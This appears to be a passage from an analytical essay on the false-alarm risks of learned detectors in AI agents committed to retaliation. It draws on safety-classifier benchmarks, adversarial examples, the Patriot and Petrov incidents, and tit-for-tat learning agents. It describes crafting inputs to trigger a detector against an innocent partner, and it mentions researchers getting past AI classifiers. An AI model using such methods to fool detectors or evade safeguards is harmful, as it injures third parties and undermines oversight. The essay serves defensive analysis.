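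Replacing one detector with another can change F completely. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from written safety policies, Llama Guard 1 flagged none of the harmless prompts in one legal category, Llama Guard 2 flagged all of them, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 87.5%. The samples appear small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The zero may also be misleading, since a classifier that never flags anything would get the same result.

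Operators sometimes accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic retrained the classifier to block their method, which made it flag routine coding and debugging more often.

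Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later retraining cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in internal tests. Anthropic claimed 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1.

A wide margin is defensible when a false alarm means the user gets a weaker answer and the company can fix the classifier a few weeks later. An operator who used the same margin in an agent committed to retaliate would be accepting repeated undeserved punishments, which retraining could not undo.

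### Reliance on incidental features

A classifier learns whatever features separate the labels in its training data, and these may have little to do with provocation. If most threats in the training set mention weapons and most harmless messages do not, the word "weapon" alone can raise the score. Once deployed, the classifier will flag a museum curator's message about an antique weapon as well as an extortionist's threat.

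*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tests this with a language model that classifies requests without special training. The model flagged 85 of 238 harmless requests, or 35.7%. When the researchers kept the sensitive keywords but changed the words that showed the kind of question, the model still gave a probability of violation above 88%. Inserting penal terms into neutral questions increased its false alarms by 84%.

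Training on similar material reduced the false positives to one in 238. That is a large improvement, but a single error in a sample this small is compatible with a true rate above 2%, and the test questions came from the same domain as the training material.

User complaints are weaker evidence of similar problems in deployed systems. SC Media reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about Anthropic's tools flagging apparently harmless content. Users said the classifier had blocked prompts in Russian, structural biology content and cybersecurity teaching material. Complaints can't establish a false-positive rate because nobody counts the requests that went through. The users who complained may also have left out relevant details.

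A learned detector will repeatedly raise false alarms about a partner who writes in a language or works in a field unlike those in its training data. Waiting for a second alarm before retaliating would therefore do little to protect that partner.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

An operator might try to limit the damage by having the agent retaliate only when the detector is nearly certain. This works if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the events it gives a 90% probability of being provocations are provocations.

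Many classifiers turn a raw score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 2 becomes 88%, and a score of 10 becomes 99.995%. The formula has no output for "unlike anything in the training data". An unfamiliar input with unusually large values can land far from the boundary between the two categories, and the classifier will then report near certainty about it.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how reliable networks' probabilities remain when the inputs change. They trained networks on handwritten digits, then rotated or moved the digits by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell for every method they tested. Adjusting the probabilities using a validation set made them reliable on ordinary test images but not on rotated or moved ones. When they showed the networks images that were not digits, most methods still gave confident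 predictions.

The test was repeated on two sets of photographs with 80 distortions. An ensemble, which combines several independently trained networks, worked best under strong shift, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Ensembles help because their members tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on strange ones. An ensemble can still be confidently wrong if every network has learned the same incidental feature from the same data.

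On unfamiliar inputs, an overconfident detector will report a clear provocation, so the agent will apply the full punishment instead of the milder response that Baliga and colleagues recommend for doubtful cases.

### Inputs crafted to cause retaliation

Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a neural network misclassify it. They call the altered images adversarial examples. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's score, and then change every pixel slightly to move the score in the direction he wants.

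Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other pixel by 0.01 increases the score by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. That would take an average harmless image past the threshold of 3.09. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05. A detector can therefore pass every test with random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

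An attacker could exploit a detector's errors to make a committed agent retaliate against a third party. For example, a company's agent might be committed to cutting off any partner that sends it malicious files. A competitor that wants to damage one of these partners could prepare a harmless document, adjust it until a copy of the detector flags it, and publish it where the partner will find it useful. When the partner forwards the document to the company, the agent cuts the partner off. Checking the sender's identity would not reveal the trick, because the partner did send the file.

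A low F provides little protection here, because F is an average over events that nobody designed to score high. If each random variation of a harmless document has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the threshold, a competitor that privately tries 5,000 variations has a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes. It then sends only that one. The need to deter also helps the competitor, since an operator has to announce what the agent will punish, and the competitor learns from this what to imitate.

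As with Lando's mistakes of identity, good behaviour may do nothing to lower the partner's risk.

The *COGNIT-Guard* results suggest that the competitor might be able to set off a poorly trained detector just by adding a few penal terms, without calculating anything. This is an inference from how such classifiers behave. Researchers usually test safety classifiers for missed harmful content rather than false alarms. Sharma and colleagues, for example, offered participants up to $15,000 to get harmful information past the classifiers.

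### When the categories do not fit

In all the cases so far, someone with full information could say whether the detector was right. Ontological mismatch is harder because the commitment may not determine what counts as right.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, analysed the general problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and what states the world can be in, and its goal may refer to things in that model. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a definite goal until someone translates the old one.

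In a simpler example from de Blanc, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. The natural translation of its goal is still the right end, but de Blanc allows that one step short of it is just about plausible, since the corridor is longer than expected. Both readings fit everything the agent wanted under the old model, and the goal doesn't determine which to use.

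De Blanc's solution is a function φ that assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one. To evaluate a new state x, the agent averages U, its old goal, over φ(x). De Blanc chooses φ so that each model predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. In the corridor example, a computer search matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and divided the new middle location about equally between the two old middle locations. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

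The same difficulty arises when an agent committed to punishing any "attack on our servers" encounters an automated security scan. Suppose the operator had only customers and intruders in mind when writing the commitment. A research group's program then connects to the servers, looks for known weaknesses, and reports them to the owner. At least three translations of "attack" correctly separate customers from intruders.

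| Meaning given to "attack" | Customer | Intruder | Security scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a way in | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intending harm | No | Yes | No |
| Acting without permission | No | Yes | Depends on who can give permission |

More examples of customers and intruders would not help choose between the rows, because all three readings classify them the same way. A better translation function might not help either. In de Blanc's corridor, dividing the middle location between two old ones was harmless because the agent valued both equally. But if φ divides the scan equally between "customer" and "intruder", the agent still has to decide whether to retaliate.

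De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which do not change when its model does. An operator could similarly define an attack as whatever the detector scores above 3.09. The trigger would then always have a clear meaning, but no alarm could count as false, even if the event was harmless. De Blanc rejects the approach because designers care about the outside world, and the agent's inputs are only a proxy for it.

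The practical solution is often to use information from outside the event. Anthropic says in its explanation of its cybersecurity classifiers that legitimate and harmful penetration testing differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It classes scans of publicly accessible systems as lower risk but still blocks many requests in that category. Security professionals whose work the classifiers interrupt can apply to Anthropic for verification so that fewer of their requests are blocked.

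An agent could likewise check a register of authorised scanners before retaliating. The register would cover only the exceptions somebody had thought of, and the agent would have to consult it correctly. Some users in SC Media's report said Anthropic's system had failed to recognise exemptions it had already approved. Language models can use background knowledge to interpret a written condition, which helps in some unforeseen cases but also causes errors.

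### What abstention can repair

A detector can also abstain. Chow's rule, the simplest method, abstains whenever the probability of the more likely answer is below a chosen level. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) compares several methods on software that checks whether portraits meet international standards for identity photographs. A simple statistical adjustment lowered F from 14.5% to 4.8%. Chow's rule brought F to 2.7% and sent 9.6% of photographs back for a retake. A rule that treated the two kinds of error differently brought F to 1.5% and sent back 7.3%.

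When a detector abstains on a photograph, it is usually easy to take another, but nobody can ask an attacker to repeat an attack. If the committed agent does nothing when its detector abstains, it will miss some provocations. Suppose the agent's detector has T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, and it faces the earlier rival, who holds back only if T − F is at least 0.4. If abstention lowers F to 0.05 and T to 0.6, the difference is 0.55 and the threat still deters the rival. But a rival can choose to attack in unfamiliar ways. If that lowers T to 0.4 while F stays at 0.05, the difference is 0.35 and the threat no longer deters the rival.

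Passing doubtful cases to a more accurate second check avoids some of this loss. In Anthropic's newer system, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, so the first stage can tolerate more false positives. If the first stage flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirmed 1% of those, F would be 0.05%. That 1% must be measured on harmless exchanges the first stage flagged, and the second stage may well misclassify them for the same reason. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes another way to reduce the harm. Past certain thresholds, the company may temporarily limit a user's access while it reviews the activity.

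Another approach is to train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests this on kinds of data the second model had not seen. The best group of methods, which show a language model examples of earlier judgements, identified right and wrong decisions 10 to 26 percentage points more accurately than always trusting the original classifier. The gains shrank as the original classifier improved, so they would probably be smallest for an operator who already had the best detector available.

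Conformal prediction can mathematically guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. Suppose an operator collects 999 harmless events and sets the threshold at their highest score. If the next harmless event comes from the same source, each of the 1,000 scores is equally likely to be the highest (ignoring ties). The new event therefore has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the distribution of scores. With fewer than 999 examples, the method can't guarantee an F of 0.1% unless it sometimes rules out flagging any event.

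The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new events is equally likely. If harmless events start to score higher, the newest one is more likely than the others to rank first, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is also an average over all harmless events, so F can be much higher for a small group of them. Even without a shift, a method with a guarantee is not necessarily the most accurate. In the test with identity photographs, a conformal method that treated each category separately had an F of 3.9% and sent back 10.4%, both worse than Chow's rule.

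In principle, an operator can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. Leong tried this with four safety classifiers, and for three of them it failed without warning. His program estimated the weights by learning to tell old inputs from new ones. It separated them perfectly, which pushed every weight to its minimum allowed value, so the correction had no effect. For one kind of shift, compressing the data to 32 dimensions beforehand increased the share of cases covered, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. He did not measure whether it helped with other kinds of shift.

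All of these repairs would be easier if a detector could reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a program can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove that no method can succeed in every situation. The basic difficulty is that two situations can supply identical training data but differ in their unfamiliar inputs. The program has to produce the same detector for both, and that detector may be wrong in one.

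The problem is worst when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as they would if a hired tester and a spy sent the same messages. Learning a detector is possible under narrower conditions, for instance when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that the existing theory is too pessimistic, since OOD detectors work reasonably well in practice. It shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the situation. This is encouraging for a developer who can keep collecting data and correcting mistakes. But the operator of a committed agent has to decide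 beforehand that the detector has seen enough examples, and the weaker standard gives her no single number that is enough for every situation.

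## Patriot missiles in 2003 and Soviet nuclear warning in 1983

Armed forces have connected automated threat detectors to weapons for decades. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack in 1983 when there was none. Engineers had programmed the Patriot's criteria for recognising a threat, and a conventional algorithm processed the Soviet satellite data, so neither system used a learned detector.

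Most of the causes that investigators found would matter just as much with a learned detector. Real attacks were rare, the evidence that could have corrected a mistake was missing, and some operators had learned not to question the computer. But investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see which were too broad, whereas a learned detector has only weights, not written criteria. Neural networks are also open to the crafted inputs discussed earlier, and attackers can corrupt their training data. However, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that rule-based systems often perform poorly in new situations because they can only follow the rules people gave them. A learned detector might have handled some of these cases better, because it can weigh more evidence than a short list of criteria covers.

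These cases are only analogous to committed retaliation, because a Patriot crew fires to stop an incoming missile rather than to punish anyone, and the Soviet officers could still decide not to act. But in both cases, people had prepared a response and set the condition for it in advance, and a machine evaluated whether that condition was met.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, British Tornado jet ZG710 was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer began tracking the aircraft and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. The battery sent an identification request and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

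According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Royal Air Force board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors and found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement. The minister who announced the findings told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft. US Central Command officials said that a failure in the Tornado's identification equipment had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

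The British board first considered the classification criteria, which engineers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. This made the criteria very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broader criteria detect more kinds of missile, but they also cause more false alarms, and the extra coverage is useless against an enemy who has none of the additional kinds. The operator of a learned detector could make the same mistake by training it on every recorded type of attack and then using it against a rival capable of only two or three.

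The missing reply also counted as evidence. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio challenge automatically. A missile never answers, so silence suggests a missile, but less strongly the more often friendly aircraft fail to answer. If one friendly aircraft in 1,000 is silent, silence is 1,000 times as likely from a missile as from a friend, but if one in ten is silent, it is only ten times as likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, so silence was weaker evidence than it would have been with reliable equipment.

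The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and found that the cockpit might not display some failures of this kind. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

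The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. Having the codes might not have prevented it, though, because a power failure may have disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, including Mode 1.

The crew also could not easily compare its screen with anyone else's. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

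The crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or recognising false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

That finding suggests a simple safeguard: a committed agent could retaliate only after a score has stayed above the threshold for a set time, instead of as soon as the score crosses it. This helps when further evidence would show that an event is harmless. Waiting is dangerous for a Patriot crew, because a real missile could destroy its radar. An agent whose purpose is to punish can often wait much longer, because punishment can deter even when it is late, as long as it is certain.

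### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending over 30 days. Patriot crews engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to one.

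About 60 Patriot fire units took part, and each could observe many of the flights, so the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a very small chance of error on each could lead to a shootdown. If there were two million, the two shootdowns would correspond to an F of one in a million for the detector and crew together. That is 500 times lower than the rate of the best safety classifier described earlier.

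In the other shootdown, the Patriot system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. Someone approved the launch and the pilot died, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, so both losses began when a computer classified an aircraft as a missile, which is an event error in the terms used here.

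If we count the nine Iraqi missiles and the two friendly aircraft, about 82% of the targets were real threats. This figure depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. With 900 missiles and the same two mistakes, it would have been 99.8%. The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. It said that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but the design was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many aircraft in the air. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

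The crew of a US aircraft also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile system and fired on it. Forces on the same side had thus mistaken each other for enemies without any provocation. If both had been agents committed to retaliate, one false alarm could have started a lasting conflict, as it does between grim trigger players. But these forces shared a command that could tell them about the mistake.

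### Later findings on friendly fire

A more recent American investigation also concerned an aircraft mistaken for a missile. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets belonging to the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, shooting down one and narrowly missing the other. The crew of the downed jet ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people aboard the cruiser had identified that jet as an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing.

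The U.S. Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable and blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversight. In its summary, the Navy lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group of ships, and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members who challenge a mistaken decision) on the cruiser. The investigators also judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The British board, by contrast, found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules, and it criticised the rules themselves.

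In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* quotes US Central Command as saying that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the jets down and that an investigation was under way. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the three losses as friendly fire. The US military does not appear to have published an explanation of the cause.

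It isn't clear that an automated system was responsible. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired at the jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait a day earlier. If the report is right, the detector was a person under great pressure, and Schelling would expect people in that situation to demand less evidence before firing.

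### What the Soviet satellites reported in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five launches in all, which raised the warning to a missile attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says the first alarm apparently went automatically through the whole chain of command to the General Staff.

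Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. The operators could also look at the picture from the satellites' sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that he considered the alarm false. A military commission later reportedly found that the software had incorrectly processed the signal in difficult lighting conditions, a failure that resembles distribution shift.

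Petrov gave other reasons for his judgement besides the missing visual confirmation. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that the Americans would not have started a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. The satellite system had officially entered service only nine months earlier, and he knew it produced false alarms. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that he trusted ground-based radar more, and that the radar, which would have detected incoming missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

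Petrov's first two reasons concern the base rate and the kind of attack to expect, neither of which the satellite software used. They helped him reject a false alarm, but they would also have been reasons to doubt a real attack that began with five missiles.

Podvig considers the danger from the 1983 Soviet alarm "somewhat exaggerated", although popular accounts often say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He finds no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to accept the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's report. Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, although this one was serious enough for the military to set up a high-level commission. Podvig also warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

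### A retaliation that could wait

Podvig thinks the danger was smaller mainly because Soviet procedure did not allow a launch on an alarm alone. In peacetime, the weapons were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff considered an alarm valid, the leaders would confer and could issue a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could decide not to respond, for instance if they thought a single explosion was an accident.

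The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military assumed that only about 15% of its mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. An agent that can retaliate after being hit does not have to act on a warning. The operator of a committed AI agent could similarly protect the agent's means of retaliation and have it respond to confirmed damage rather than to signs of an attack.

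The Soviet plan was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating, to be certain that an attack was real. Waiting for damage usually does far less harm when an agent is punishing broken contracts or computer intrusions. In the early 1980s, Soviet planners also began to shorten the wait so that they could launch while an attack was still in progress. Russia's published doctrine now mentions launching on reliable warning data, though Podvig notes that the statement may be meant to create uncertainty and does not show that launching on warning is the preferred option.

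Other false alarms ended without a launch. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme on the live computer to show an official how the system worked. Command centres up to the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system treated the path of an American missile in calibration data as real.

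In 1995, a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from that site. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to consult military leaders, but Podvig finds that the evidence strongly contradicts this. A register of harmless exceptions, like the list of authorised scanners considered earlier, could include such a launch and still fail if the entry did not reach the operators.

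### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet leaders' willingness to wait created another problem, since an attack might kill them before they could give the order. Perimeter was one of the systems intended to solve it. It used special missiles that could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos, bypassing the intermediate levels of command. By Podvig's account, a reserve command post could issue such an order if four conditions held:

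- the leadership had already given the preliminary command;
- the post had confirmed nuclear explosions;
- the post had established that the national leadership was lost;
- the post had established that the General Staff's central command post was lost.

It is not known how much freedom the people at the reserve post had. In the version often called the Dead Hand, the post would issue the order automatically once the conditions were met, perhaps with no one involved. Blair (1993) described Russian launching under such conditions as automatic. He added that American commanders had long had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. RAND, the American research institute, also describes the Dead Hand as automated, and treats a false indication of attack by the system as one of three paths to accidental nuclear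 war.

Podvig, drawing on Soviet documents, reaches a different conclusion. The documents suggest that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which the leadership could activate during high tension and announce to the adversary. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Podvig's account deserves more weight on this point because it rests on documents about the decision, but it does not settle how much a surviving officer could have questioned the order. Perimeter was therefore probably less of an irrevocable commitment than the name Dead Hand suggests.

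WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was guaranteed would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning during a crisis. On this view, a commitment to retaliate later can reduce the danger from false alarms now. It does so only if the later trigger is much more reliable than the early warning it replaces.

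Perimeter's conditions would be hard to meet by accident, but they are not independent. A single accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could kill the leadership, destroy the General Staff's command post and be detected as a nuclear explosion. If the leaders had already given the preliminary command during a crisis, all four conditions would be met. A surviving officer might suspect an accident, as Podvig says Soviet leaders might have, but an automatic system would launch.

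### The value of requiring two detectors

The same problem limits any rule that requires several detectors to agree. Suppose an agent retaliates only if two detectors report a provocation, and each detector has F = 0.001. If their errors are independent, the probability that both flag a given harmless event is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one false alarm in ten comes from a cause that affects both detectors. When one of them raises a false alarm, the other has at least a 10% chance of doing the same. Both will then flag about one harmless event in 10,000 (0.001 × 0.1). Although 90% of each detector's false alarms are unrelated to the other's, joint false alarms are about a hundred times as common as before.

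Requiring both detectors to agree also makes the agent miss more provocations. If each detector has T = 0.95 and their misses are independent, both will catch a provocation with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The table extends the calculation to three detectors, assuming that a shared cause affects all of them.

| Rule for retaliating | T | F with independent errors | F if one false alarm in ten is shared |
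|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both of two | 0.90 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| At least two of three | 0.99 | about 3 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All three | 0.86 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

If the detectors' errors are independent, requiring two out of three to agree is a good rule because it catches more provocations than a single detector and still has a very low F. When the detectors share errors, no rule in the table gets F below about one in 10,000. Requiring all three to agree then has almost no benefit over requiring two, and it misses more provocations.

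If one event in 10,000 is a provocation, as in the first section's example, a single detector with these rates has a precision of about 9%. Adding a second detector raises precision to 99% if their errors are independent, but only to 47% with the shared cause. The second detector is still well worth having, but an operator who assumed independence would expect about one retaliation in a hundred to be mistaken, when more than half would be.

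A rival can also exploit the requirement that both detectors agree by evading just one of them, so joint detection of deliberate attacks may fall well below 0.90. Someone who wants to cause a false alarm, however, has to fool both.

Testing each detector separately doesn't reveal how often they make the same errors. To measure that, the operator has to take the harmless events that one detector flagged and count how many the other flagged too. With F = 0.001, it takes about 100,000 harmless events to collect 100 false alarms from one detector. To confirm directly, with 95% confidence, that joint false alarms occur less than once in a million harmless events, the operator needs about three million such events with no joint false alarm. A company that monitors network traffic could collect that many, but the operator of a nuclear warning system could not.

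It is therefore often better to choose detectors that use different kinds of evidence. A satellite looks for a missile's launch, while a radar detects the missile in flight, so lighting conditions that confuse the satellite's software should not affect the radar. Two language models reading the same message are much less independent, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. Detectors that rely on the same source of information can also share its errors. In the 1978 incident, more command centres would not have helped if they had all relied on the same training data from the same radar site.

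### The crew and the officer

A person who reviews an alarm is another detector, so the same arithmetic applies. Horowitz and colleagues point out that people had the final say on whether to fire in both Patriot shootdowns. Army investigators found that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol the computer had chosen, had no broader picture to check it against, and had learned to trust the computer. If reviewers like these confirm 95% of the detector's false alarms, they reduce F by only one twentieth.

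Petrov had evidence that did not come from the algorithm, including the sensor picture and his own expectations about how a war would begin. He also had good reason to distrust the system, which was new and had a record of errors. Podvig lists this unreliability among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators tended to read ambiguous signals as malfunctions. A more accurate detector may receive less scrutiny. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which participants with very good but imperfect automation made more mistakes. They tended to miss problems the system did not report, and trusted it even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger.

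Petrov's single correct decision is very weak evidence that human review works if the reviewer is sceptical enough. A reviewer who recognised only half of all false alarms would still have had an even chance of recognising this one. More importantly, an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have made the correct decision in 1983, but would have missed any real attack. To judge a reviewer, we need to know both his T and his F, and Petrov never faced a real attack.

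The known cases are also a biased sample. Accident investigators study the false alarms that Patriot crews acted on, but the ones crews dismissed rarely leave a public record. Petrov became famous because his decision turned out well. We therefore can't estimate how reliable human review is by comparing the numbers of famous successes and failures.

An incident from the mid-1970s provides slightly better evidence, because many people faced the same false signal. A malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces, and all but one recognised it as an error. That is an impressive result for each centre, but even a low error rate at each one can make an error likely somewhere in the system. If each of 30 centres independently had a one-in-30 chance of obeying a false order, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would obey.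 The order only raised the alert level, so obeying it was far less serious than launching a missile.

People also make mistakes without a false reading from an automated detector. RFE/RL reports that less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean aircraft with 269 people on board and claimed they had mistaken it for a military plane.

An operator could measure how well a reviewer tells attacks from false alarms by mixing simulations of both into the reviewer's normal work without identifying them. The test is realistic only if the reviewer believes that the response is live. But if it is live, a simulated attack can cause real retaliation. The 1978 warning of a Chinese attack began as a demonstration on a live system.

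## Game-playing agents that learn to detect and punish defection

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Researchers have used this method to build agents that follow a fixed rule for punishing defection but rely on learned estimates to decide when a partner has defected. These are the closest existing examples of a committed agent with a learned detector, although the stakes are low. None of the papers discussed here reports its detector's false-positive rate during play, but some of their results allow a rough estimate of how much harm false alarms do.

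### Keeping a running total of a partner's gains

Tit-for-tat only has to check the other player's last move, but in a video game no single joystick move counts as defection. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) adapts the strategy to such games as approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

They tested it on two games. In Coins, two players move around a grid and earn one point for each coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses two points. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, a player who scores earns one point and the opponent loses two, so the pair does best when nobody scores.

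An amTFT agent works as follows:

1. Before play, it learns two policies by playing against copies of itself. Maximising its own reward produces a selfish policy, and maximising the sum of both players' rewards produces a cooperative one.
2. During play, it follows the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's moves with the move that policy would have made.
3. If the moves differ, it estimates how much reward the partner stands to gain from the departure. It gets the estimate from a neural network or by simulating many continuations of the game.
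4. It adds this gain to a running total, the partner's debit.
5. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the partner's gain. Then it cooperates again.

A partner gains about a point by taking a coin of the wrong colour, and roughly nothing by walking around an obstacle the other way.

The agent could punish every positive gain if its estimates were perfect, but the network makes errors, the number of simulations is limited, and a partner that learned to cooperate in a separate training run will move a little differently. Suppose a partner's departures are all harmless, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With no threshold, the agent would punish about half of the departures because they would look profitable.

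A threshold of one point prevents most of these false alarms early on, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. But the debit still drifts at random. The chance that it has passed one point at least once is about 3% after 25 departures, 30% after 100 and 60% after 400. A consistent error is worse. If the network overestimates every gain by 0.02 points, the debit will reach the threshold after about 50 harmless departures. The right threshold therefore depends on how long the game will last.

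Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a version that, like grim trigger, never resumes cooperation. Its play ended in defection, as the earlier calculation would suggest.

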